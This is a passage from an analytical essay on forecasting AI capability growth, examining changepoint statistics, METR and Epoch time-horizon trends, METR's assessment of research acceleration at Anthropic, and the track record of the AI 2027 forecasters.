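| None (straight line) | 5.1 |
| January 2023 | 2.6 |
| July 2023 | 1.9 |
| January 2024 | 0.9 |
| July 2024 | 1.9 |
| January 2025 | 3.0 |

The search finds the right date here. But a bend never makes the fit worse, even when the true trend is straight, so the analyst has to charge for the extra freedom. A common way is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

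$$\text{BIC} = n \ln\frac{\text{RSS}}{n} + k \ln n$$

RSS is the total squared error, $n$ is the number of models and $k$ is the number of fitted quantities. A lower score is better. The straight line has $k = 2$ and scores −0.8. The best bent line has $k = 4$, because $\tau$ counts as a fitted quantity, and scores −12.1, so its better fit justifies the two extra fitted quantities.

Searching for the date of a change also makes the change look more statistically significant than it is. If the analyst fixes the date in advance, the usual test finds a bend in a truly straight series 5% of the time. If the analyst tries every date in the middle 60% of the period and tests only the best one, the rate rises to roughly 15%, because each date tried is another chance to mistake noise for a bend. Bringing the rate back to 5% means requiring the estimated change to be about 2.5 standard errors from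 zero instead of 2. Choosing the date by looking at the graph has much the same effect. The safest check is to simulate many straight series with the same release dates and scatter as the real data, run the same search on each, and count how often it finds a bend at least as large as the real one.

Recent changes are especially hard to detect. For $n$ models spread evenly over $T$ years, with scatter $\sigma$ and a share $p$ of the period before the change, the standard error of $c$ is about

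$$\frac{\sqrt{3}\,\sigma}{T\sqrt{n}\,\big(p(1-p)\big)^{3/2}}$$

With 14 models over three years and a scatter of half a doubling, a change in pace from two doublings a year to four would be 3.2 standard errors if it happened halfway through the period, which would pass the stricter test. If it happened four-fifths of the way through, the same change would be only 1.7 standard errors and would fail.

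The choice of models can also bias the slope. Trend lines usually include only models that beat every earlier one, which favors lucky measurements. If this bias stays constant, it raises the whole line without changing the slope. But companies now release models more often, so more models may compete for each record, which would increase the bias. There is no bias on average with one contender per record, but with four equally good contenders, the best measurement is typically about 1.4 times the true horizon, if single measurements scatter by half a doubling. Moving from one contender to four over two years would add a quarter of a doubling per year to the slope, even with no extra progress.

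### Three doubling times from one table

METR's January 2026 table gives different doubling times depending on where the fit begins.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Doublings a year | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 1.9 | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 2.8 | 7 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 | 17 times |

The three estimates aren't independent, because every row includes the models released since 2024, and the first row differs from the last only by adding older ones. The table is still strong evidence that one straight line doesn't describe the whole period, because random error alone would seldom produce gaps this large. It doesn't show when the pace changed, since a single bend and a gradual acceleration would both make the doubling time fall as the window gets shorter.

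A steeper fitted line doesn't show that the pace changed for good, because a one-off jump inside the window also steepens the line. A jump of $J$ doublings halfway through a window of $T$ years adds about $1.5J/T$ to the slope. If the true pace had stayed at 1.9 doublings a year, an eightfold jump in the middle of 2024–25 would be enough to produce the 89-day doubling time. That would be a very large jump, but a twofold jump would still explain a third of the difference between the two rates, and a faster pace would have to explain the rest.

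Some of the difference is measurement drift. METR's new tasks widened the gaps between models, and the early end of the 2019 series uses values from the old suite. The March 2026 correction matters less. Even if it cut the newest horizons by 20% and left those of early 2024 unchanged, the doubling time would rise only from 89 days to about 93. How human times are treated also matters little. According to ErnestScribbler, accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. If the oldest model had the smallest increase and the newest the largest, that would add a fifth of a doubling over the whole series.

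The best reply to the worry about searching the data for a bend is that Kwa and colleagues already saw signs of faster progress from 2024 in their original March 2025 paper. Models released after that could have returned to the old trend, but they didn't. Checking the faster pace against later models is a fairer test than finding a bend in data that were all available beforehand, though the change of task suite makes the test less clean.

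### Epoch's bend in 2024

Epoch AI found a similar change on its Capabilities Index. In data up to December 2025, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward, an increase of about 90% in the pace. In data up to September 2026, the best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 onward, so the pace has been roughly steady since the change.

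Naam's rule of thumb is that a gain of five points corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon, so 15 points a year implies one doubling every four months. This is between METR's doubling times since 2023 and since 2024. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the rule comes from comparing the two measures.

Finding the best bend in a single series doesn't show whether another shape would fit just as well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight shapes, including a straight line, a line with a bend chosen by BIC, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each shape to the data up to some date, scored how well it forecast models from the following six months, then moved the date forward by one observation and repeated the process. Curves that bend only to follow noise score badly on this test.

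Epoch did this for four measures: its own index, METR's horizons, a combined mathematics index, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. On the first three, the best forecasts came from two lines, one for models trained to reason at length before answering and one for all others. The reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves forecast nearly as well, so Epoch doesn't claim a precise growth rate.

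Splitting the models by type avoids having to search for the date when the pace changed, although the analysts already knew roughly when that was when they chose the split. The split also can't isolate the cause, because heavier reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), longer reasoning and more computation per answer all arrived within a few months of one another.

Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, to see whether the choice of record-setters had produced the result. One used only the main numbered releases of three large companies. Another drew a line between successive records and read off a value for every day, so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress. The main conclusions held each time. (The daily values are no extra evidence, of course. Turning 15 models into a thousand days doesn't make the slope any better known.)

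WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Companies may not have trained models for its conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. But the data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis could easily have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

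### METR's bend in October 2025

In November 2026, METR reported a second, later change, this one at a single company. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. They measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

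METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is somewhat too narrow if the analysts also picked October 2025 by looking at the same scores.

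The estimate uses unreleased models. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026. The company's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model had given a speed-up of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer unreleased models.

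These extra data points may not be fully independent. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two internal scores have the same dates as public models and suspects the scores come from other versions of the same underlying models. The scores in each pair differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points.

The main alternative to METR's reading is that Claude Mythos, a larger model than Anthropic's earlier ones, produced a one-off jump. Rodriguez, of 80,000 Hours, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that a much bigger training run usually brings such a jump. Allowing for it, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. The newsletter thezvi accepts that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change, but argues that the internal models rule this out.

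The jump wouldn't have to be very large. METR's trend since October 2025 rises by about 29 points a year, which implies that the earlier trend rose by about 15. At 1.4 times that earlier pace, the trend would rise by 21 points a year. A jump of five points, or roughly one doubling of the time horizon, would lift the fitted slope from 21 to 29 if it came halfway through the year.

dprkay had an AI model redraw METR's graph with various sets of models. Leaving out the smaller Sonnet models and allowing a jump at Mythos gave a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. If the faster pace began only ten weeks after an early version of Mythos was available, the figure was 1.69. These are informal fits to a handful of points, but they show that a jump and a faster pace can both be present. METR, Ord and dprkay all find some acceleration, and differ over how much of it will last.

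METR says it is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training computation. That counts against one explanation of the slope, but dprkay suggests it may not rule out a jump, because Mythos Preview's training computation could have been on trend compared with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, with Opus 4.7 and 4.8 well below the trend.

### Why the two bends fall in different years

Epoch finds that the pace of progress changed once, in 2024, and then stayed steady. METR finds another change in late 2025. The two analyses use different models, indexes and dates, and the difference in models seems to matter most.

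The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued in a comment on METR's report that the industry's best score began rising faster in 2024 because OpenAI's models began improving faster. The comment is in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of notes begun in 2024. OpenAI led for a while after its speed-up. Anthropic's models did not speed up until about a year later, by a similar factor, and then took the lead. On this account, each company's rate of progress doubled once, and the best score never sped up twice.

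METR's checks partly support this. When it included models from all developers, its estimate of the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's explanation is that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also warns, according to Infobae, that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would raise the ratio without any increase in the current pace.

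The index is a less likely explanation, because nostalgebraist finds the same change in Epoch's ordinary index as in Anthropic's AECI. Rodriguez mentions a similar check by the economist Karthik Tadepalli, who used public data and expected to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it. AECI may still affect the size of the estimate, and we know much less about how Anthropic builds it than about the index Epoch publishes.

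Epoch's first estimate came too early to detect the later change in pace, since it had only two months of data after October 2025. The pace still looked steady in September 2026, with almost a year of data. That may be because Epoch's index contains only public models, and because a 1.4-fold change late in a short series is easy to miss.

Anthropic's earlier pace of about 15 points a year on AECI is close to the whole industry's pace on Epoch's index after 2024, which is a difficulty for nostalgebraist's account. If a point means the same on both scales, Anthropic was already improving at the industry's faster rate before October 2025 and then sped up further. But the scales may differ, so this comparison isn't conclusive. A better test would use Anthropic's scores on Epoch's index for the same models and dates.

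Outsiders can't check most of METR's case, because Anthropic could redact anything non-public and removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. The Indian Express quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. Rodriguez reports that the redacted evidence made METR take the twofold figure more seriously. Readers can reasonably give some weight to that judgement, because METR saw the data and took no payment. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreement within METR's team, and the public part of the case is a short benchmark series that also fits a smaller change.

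This uncertainty matters because Anthropic has promised extra security measures once its models speed up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August the company said the speed-up was below a factor of 2. According to Rodriguez, METR calculated 1.97 from the private numbers, but the scores are too noisy to distinguish that from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold. Anthropic has since said in a stock-market filing that it has crossed the factor-of-2 threshold, partly because of what it expects from its next models.

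### A curve that levels off

Other researchers have argued that progress is about to slow down. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted METR's horizons with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

$$h(d) = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $h$ is the time horizon in minutes, $d$ is the release date and $\gamma$ is the ceiling. The curve is almost exponential at first, rises fastest at its inflection point, at half the ceiling, and then levels off. Kwa and colleagues had placed the inflection far in the future, but Ge and colleagues placed it on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

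For the 15 record-setting models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, measured on METR's first set of tasks, the sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This difference doesn't settle which curve is better, because both errors were calculated on the data used to fit the curves, and the sigmoid has an extra parameter. The errors are also in minutes, whereas METR's curve was fitted to the logarithms of the time horizons. A mean squared error of 340 over 15 models means the squared errors total 5,100, which a single miss of about 71 minutes would produce. Errors on early models hardly count, because being wrong by a factor of ten about a horizon of a few seconds is an error of less than a minute.

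The sigmoid looks like a much worse fit on a logarithmic scale. Its doubling time gets longer throughout and is twice its early value by the inflection point, but METR's table shows shorter doubling times for recent models.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their test is in-sample and that comparing errors from differently fitted curves isn't fair. They say they only mean to show that the exponential forecast is fragile, not to offer a rigorous one of their own. Still, their curve predicts a ceiling that can be checked against later models. On the first set of tasks, the best horizon in June 2025 was a little under two hours, so the ceiling is less than four hours. Strong models have longer horizons on the second set, where the ceiling would be roughly six or seven hours.

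METR's estimates for models measured since then are above the simple sigmoid's ceiling. Its standard estimates are about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview is at least 16 hours. No single estimate is conclusive. The intervals for Opus 4.6 and Sol both start at 5 hours, and the strictest re-analysis of Opus 4.6 gives 5 hours 20 minutes. But all three estimates would have to be much too high for the ceiling to be right, so the simple sigmoid has probably failed.

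The paper's second model is harder to test. It treats a model's horizon as a product of its basic ability and its reasoning:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

Both $b$ and $r$ are sigmoids, and $r$ is zero for models without reasoning training. Basic ability reaches its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning in June 2026. The researchers also prove that a product of several sigmoids spaced out in time can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. A long exponential trend could therefore be a series of separate advances, each starting as the previous one slows, and the trend would end when no new advance arrived.

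In the paper, this model has a mean squared error of 204, a worse fit than the simple sigmoid. It stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so results from AI models released before then can't be evidence against it. The evidence since then is mostly unfavourable. AECI scores were still rising quickly in October, and Kinniment and colleagues described capabilities in November as "improving rapidly". But growth continues for some time after an inflection, and METR has published few time horizons for the latest AI models. Another year of measurements would test the model much better than the five months so far.

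### A jump or a lasting change

If progress comes as a chain of advances, any bend in the data could be the start of a faster trend or just another advance arriving. To separate these, the analyst can add a step to the bent line:

$$y = a + b\,t + d\,S(t) + c\,\max(0,\; t-\tau) + \varepsilon$$

$S(t)$ is 0 before the change and 1 after it, so $d$ is the size of the jump. After a pure jump, new models lie on a line parallel to the old one, whereas after a lasting change of pace they keep moving further from the old line. The two cases look alike soon after the change, which is why Ord and METR can read the same scores so differently.

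A jump can look like a steeper slope for several months. In late November METR published an analysis of OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. It showed a sudden acceleration. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a possible explanation, which is that delayed work arrived all at once. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this stage of training, and its president Greg Brockman described the model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming together. The company could then have trained several larger models in quick succession with computing power it already had. If so, the fast pace would end when the backlog is used up. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have considered it.

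The most direct evidence would be the scores of models released after the suspected jump, measured on the same edition of the same index. From October 2026, the scores of Anthropic's models should rise by about 15 points in six months at METR's estimated pace, 11 at Ord's and 8 at the old one. Versions of one model can differ by nearly two points, so scores in April 2027 could distinguish the fastest pace from the slowest, but might not distinguish either from Ord's. By October 2027, the predicted total rises are 29, 21 and 15 points, which would be much easier to tell apart.

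Comparing models of the same size would help sooner, because it removes the jump that comes from a bigger training run. Among Mythos models, dprkay finds a slope of 27 to 29 points a year, which is evidence for a lasting change, but the line is fitted to very few models. The slope is steeper among the smaller Opus models, at about 35 points a year. If both trends continued, the lines would soon cross, so at least part of the Opus improvement is probably catching up, perhaps through training on Mythos's outputs.

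Other companies' results would help identify the cause of Anthropic's current acceleration. METR guesses that about 80% of it comes from Anthropic using AI in its research. If so, companies with equally capable agents should speed up too, and OpenAI's progress should accelerate again, as it did in 2024. If the acceleration instead comes from Anthropic adopting large-scale reinforcement learning late, as nostalgebraist suspects, OpenAI has already had that gain, and Anthropic's pace should stay constant or fall back as the gain runs out.

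## Forecasting from a moving trend and setting an expiry date

A forecaster has to choose which growth rate to extend, even without knowing whether the latest change in the trend will last. Poleg, who charts METR's results on the website Old/New, gives a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole series and about 129 days for models since 2023. Starting from a time horizon of 12 hours, the first rate gives 46 hours after a year and the second gives 85. One way to choose between them is to test how well each would have forecast results we already know.

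### The rolling-origin test

Epoch AI compared its eight curves with a *rolling-origin test*, in which the forecaster goes back to a past date (the origin), forecasts the later results from the earlier ones, and then moves the origin forward. If $\hat H_i$ is the forecast from origin $i$ and $H_i$ is the horizon later measured, the average error over $n$ origins, in doublings, is

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\log_2\frac{\hat H_i}{H_i}\right|$$

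Forecasts for three months ahead and for a year ahead need separate scores, because a method can be good at one and bad at the other.

GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, can serve as an origin. In METR's January 2026 table its horizon is 214 minutes. One method continues the original trend of about seven months, or 207 days, per doubling. Another takes only the latest pace, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes, February 2025) to GPT-5. That was 1.83 doublings in 164 days, or one every 89 days. For Claude Opus 4.5, released 109 days after GPT-5, the two forecasts are

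$$214 \times 2^{109/207} \approx 308 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 214 \times 2^{109/89.4} \approx 498$$

The table also includes Claude Opus 4.6, released 182 days after GPT-5, and the geometric mean of the two forecasts. All horizons are in minutes.

| | 24 November 2025 | 5 February 2026 | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207-day doubling | 308 | 394 | 1.38× |
| 89-day doubling | 498 | 877 | 1.38× |
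| Geometric mean of the two | 392 | 588 | 1.22× |
| Measured | 320 | 719 | |

The slow and fast lines tie over both dates, but a forecaster would have chosen the slow line after checking in November and the fast one after checking in February.

Small changes to the data also change which line comes closest. The 719-minute estimate includes METR's March 2026 correction, while the other measurements come from the table published before it. Before the correction, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 870 minutes, which the fast line would have matched to within 1%.

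A strict test would also use only the figures that METR had published by August 2025. The first edition of its task suite gave 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 138 for GPT-5, so the latest pace was one doubling every 126 days. Starting from GPT-5's estimate, the fast line predicts 251 minutes for November and the slow line predicts 199. The first edition's estimate for Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes, so this time the fast line is closer for November.

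The measurements are too noisy to show which of the two February forecasts (6.6 and 14.6 hours) is better, since both fall within the 95% interval for Opus 4.6, which runs from 5 to 66 hours. The fast line also depends on only two models. If single measurements scatter by half a doubling, that scatter alone gives its February forecast a typical error of a factor of 2.3.

The choice of dates also affects the comparison, because both are days on which a strong new model came out. On 4 February the best horizon was still an earlier, lower one, so the slow line would have looked better. Fixed dates, such as the first of each month, avoid this bias.

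It takes many forecast origins to show that one method is slightly more accurate than another. If one method's average error is smaller by 0.1 doublings, but the difference varies by 0.5 from one origin to the next, it would take about 100 independent origins to show that the advantage isn't luck. METR's results file covers only 26 models, and neighbouring origins share most of their data, so it provides far fewer independent origins than that.

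Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) ran a test of this kind with a single origin in *The Customer Is the Builder*, a study of whether companies might build software with AI agents instead of buying it. To see how far to trust the trend in time horizons, they fitted a line to leading models from 2023 and 2024 and compared it with the eight leading models that METR measured afterwards. All eight were above the line, and the median model's horizon was 3.6 times the prediction. At a doubling time of 129 days, the forecast was nearly eight months behind.

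This is decent evidence that the older line was too slow for 2025 and early 2026, which agrees with the faster pace since 2024. But the eight misses aren't independent, because they all come from one line and one origin. If that line started too low or rose too slowly, every later model would miss in the same direction. Malo and colleagues also warn that changes in the mix of tasks and the selection of models may have contributed.

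Their own projections depend heavily on the window of data used to fit the trend. If the trend since 2023 continues, the best models will complete half of the tasks that take a person a working month by September 2027, with an interval from April 2027 to February 2028. The trend since 2019 gives November 2028, nine months after that interval ends. The interval comes from resampling the models within one window, so it leaves out the uncertainty about which window to use.

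### What each method holds constant

| Method | What it holds constant | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Line through the full history | The pace since the first model | It adapts slowly to a lasting change |
| Line through a recent window | The pace since the window began | It can mistake a jump or luck for a new pace |
| Local-trend model | How much the pace tends to wander | It may misjudge a rare, large change |
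| Weighted combination | The relative accuracy of the methods | All the methods may err in the same direction |
| Model driven by computing power | The ratio of horizon growth to growth in computing power | Progress may speed up for another reason |

A *local-trend model* avoids choosing between one fixed pace and a sudden bend. It lets the slope change a little every month:

$$y_t = \ell_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \ell_{t+1} = \ell_t + b_t, \qquad b_{t+1} = b_t + \zeta_t$$

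$y_t$ is the logarithm (base 2) of the measured horizon, $\ell_t$ is its true level, and $b_t$ is the pace in doublings a month. $\varepsilon_t$ is measurement error, and $\zeta_t$ is a random change in the pace with variance $q$. If $q$ is zero, the model is a straight line. If $q$ is large, the forecast depends almost entirely on the last few results.

The forecast $h$ months ahead is $\ell_t + h\,b_t$. If the errors in the level and the pace are independent, with variances $P_\ell$ and $P_b$, the variance of the forecast error is about

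$$P_\ell + h^2 P_b + \frac{h^3}{3}\,q$$

Suppose the forecaster knows the level to within 0.3 doublings and estimates the pace at 0.25 doublings a month, give or take 0.05, and that the pace typically changes by $q = 0.03$ from one month to the next. The forecast's typical error is then a factor of 1.3 after three months, 2 after a year and 5 after two years. A straight-line forecast with the same starting uncertainty would give a factor of only 2.4 after two years, because it leaves out the last term, which accounts for changes in pace. $q$ is hard to estimate because the pace has clearly changed only once or twice since 2019.

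A *weighted combination* averages several forecasts, preferably on the log scale. In the GPT-5 example, the geometric mean did better than either line, partly by luck, because the two lines missed in opposite directions on both dates. Measured against the uncorrected 870 minutes for Opus 4.6, the combined forecast for February would have been too low by a factor of 1.5, while the fast line would have been almost exact. The forecaster could give more weight to methods with smaller past errors, but with only a handful of forecast origins, those weights would mostly reflect chance. Equal weights are a sensible default until there are more results.

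None of these methods gives a reason for the pace to change, but the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, does. It estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argued that reinforcement learning would by then make up a sizable share of spending on computing power, so companies could no longer increase it so quickly. Anthropic's scores were still rising fast in October 2026, which counts somewhat against a slowdown in 2026, but one could still come in 2027.

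### Forecasting from computing power

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive the pace of growth in time horizons from the growth in computing power (compute). Both had grown exponentially for years, so growth in time horizons might slow if growth in compute did.

Their model has two equations. In the first, the horizon $Y$ depends on training compute $C$ multiplied by the quality of the algorithms $A$. In the second, algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute $E$:

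$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

A positive $\beta$ means that each further improvement takes more experimental compute. When $E$ grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of $A$ settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times that of $E$. If training and experimental compute also keep a fixed ratio, both grow at the same rate $g$, and the growth rate of the horizon is

$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g$$

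where $\gamma$ is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more training compute. Horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so $\gamma$ must have been constant too. The growth of horizons is then proportional to the growth of compute, and halving one halves the other.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate $\gamma$ at about 0.45 and take their value for $\lambda/\beta$, 0.95, from an earlier analysis that Whitfill co-wrote. If compute grows fourfold a year, these values give a doubling time of 6.8 months, close to METR's original estimate of seven months. If compute doubled each year instead, the doubling time would be 13.6 months.

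The proportionality depends on leaving research labour out of the second equation. The model assumes that compute for experiments limits progress, not the number or skill of the researchers. AI systems that do research would then speed up progress only if compute also grew faster, which rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems improve AI ever faster without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and call the assumption contestable. When they added human researchers to the equation, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%, but that version doesn't include AI researchers, whose numbers could grow much faster.

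Whitfill and colleagues tested the constant $\gamma$ on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within a family, the algorithms are the same and training compute varies. On logarithmic scales, horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line, with similar slopes in both families (an $R^2$ of 0.91, or 0.95 after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its compute). However, most of the horizons are estimates from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat at the top. They don't regard the test as decisive.

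The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. This moves the forecast date for a horizon of one working month at 50% success from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success, the delay is seven years.

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the doublings needed to reach them happen after the trend slows. If horizons double every seven months for two years and every 14 months after that, a milestone three doublings away arrives on time, after 21 months. One six doublings away arrives 18 months late, and one ten doublings away arrives 46 months late. The flattening in the test data would lengthen these delays. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for it, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% success rose from two years to seven.

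The seven-year figure illustrates what a slowdown in compute could do, and isn't a good prediction of when month-long tasks will arrive. It combines one company's 2025 spending plan with the old seven-month doubling time. METR's findings at Anthropic also count against the central assumption, because METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI used in research, not to faster growth in compute. Infobae reports that METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in compute, algorithms or data to progress over the next 12 months. But METR isn't confident in that conclusion, and had changed its mind several times during the review.

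The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano read the evidence differently. According to Naam, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI. If they are right, a model based on inputs would still be useful but would need current figures for them.

### The record of the AI 2027 forecasters

Tests on past data can only partly replace forecasts published in advance, because an analyst can adjust a method until it fits the past. The AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting nonprofit, has published one of the best-documented series of such forecasts.

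*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superhuman within a few years. Co-author Eli Lifland says in an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing. According to a note added to the scenario in November 2025, by the time of publication the group's single most likely year was 2027 and their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median of a forecast can differ by years. A forecaster might give 2027 a probability of 20%, more than any other year, and still think the event will more likely than not come after 2029. Anyone scoring the scenario should therefore not treat 2027 as the group's median.

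Their later estimates use three milestones. An *Automated Coder* is an AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers to do so. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* is the equivalent for the company's human researchers. *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is better than the best human experts at virtually every task.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
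| Around January 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All the forecasters: probably during 2027 |

The last revision was a response to METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that the report implies a 1.7-fold speed-up in progress due to AI itself. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

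The *Brier score* for such a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. A forecast of 4% for an event that happens scores $(1-0.04)^2 = 0.92$. That's a bad miss, but events with a 4% probability happen one time in 25, so a single miss can't show that the model was wrong.

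It's also uncertain whether the event happened. METR estimates the total speed-up at 1.3-fold to 3-fold, so AI's share, 80% on a log scale, is between 1.2-fold and 2.4-fold. The low end would be consistent with the August forecast.

Lifland and colleagues made new forecasts in several ways. In one, they kept only the simulated futures from their August model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which gave a median date of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Extrapolating Anthropic's automation figures gave late 2027, and extrapolating how much faster staff say they work gave mid-2028. Two other simple extrapolations gave dates between July and December 2027.

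The February date deserves the least trust because it comes from the extreme tail of a model that had just missed badly, and the forecasters couldn't reach a firm conclusion about why. The dates also aren't independent, because several depend on Anthropic's data or on METR's reading of it. Anthropic has redacted much of that evidence. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

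Others object more to the timing of the revision than to its direction. *Quickly, There's No Time*, from the newsletter thezvi, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and argues that people should have made a large part of this update months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying. If a forecast uses all the available evidence, the next revision should be as likely to move it later as earlier. All three of the group's revisions in 2026 moved towards earlier dates, which suggests that the group reacted too slowly. But three revisions are a small sample, and the change from the 2025 scenario to the January forecast was towards later dates.

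The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Ten resolved forecasts, for instance, are too few to check whether someone's 90% intervals are wide enough, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss two or more of the ten about a quarter of the time.

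### Errors of pace and errors of definition

The AI 2027 scenario can look too slow or far too fast, depending on the measure. Lifland and colleagues find that AI's speed-up of research is five months ahead of the scenario. Naam finds that the scenario's chart of task lengths is more than 100 times too high for real research work.

These findings can both be true, because one concerns the speed of research and the other concerns the length of tasks that agents complete at work. A forecast has an error of *pace* when the quantity it predicts grows faster or slower than expected, and an error of *definition* when the forecast and the outcome measure different things, such as performance on tests and performance in real work, or a newcomer's working time and an expert's.

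Comparing forecast and measurement at several dates can separate the two. Let the forecast $F$ double every $D_F$ months and the measured quantity $M$ every $D_M$ months. Then

$$\log_2\frac{F(t)}{M(t)} = k + t\left(\frac{1}{D_F} - \frac{1}{D_M}\right)$$

where $k$ is the gap at the start. Suppose the forecast is 10 hours in January and 40 hours in July. If measurements give 1 hour and 4 hours, the forecast is ten times too high on both dates, and its pace is right. If they give 1 hour and 2 hours, the gap has widened from 10-fold to 20-fold, so the pace is wrong as well. The starting gap $k$ can still include older errors of pace, unless the comparison begins on the day of the forecast.

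A constant error in the definition still shifts a milestone's arrival date. Naam points out that a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings. With a doubling time of four months, that gap delays the milestone by a little over two years.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) makes both kinds of change. It shortens the estimated doubling time of horizons from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. It also lowers the estimated horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one, while keeping the milestone itself the same.

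A simple calculation shows roughly how much each change contributed. From a horizon of 12 hours, the original requirement of three working years (6,000 hours) is 9.0 doublings away, and the new requirement of one working year (2,000 hours) is 7.4. Reaching the original requirement takes 49 months at 5.5 months per doubling, while reaching the new one takes 31 months at 4.25 months per doubling. The lower requirement accounts for 7 to 9 of the 18 months' difference, depending on which change is applied first. Kokotajlo's median also moved by about 18 months, but his model is more complicated and the match may be a coincidence.

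So a large part of that revision may have been unrelated to how fast models were improving. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. In August they therefore added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. These methods also have problems of definition, since programmers may overstate their own speed-up.

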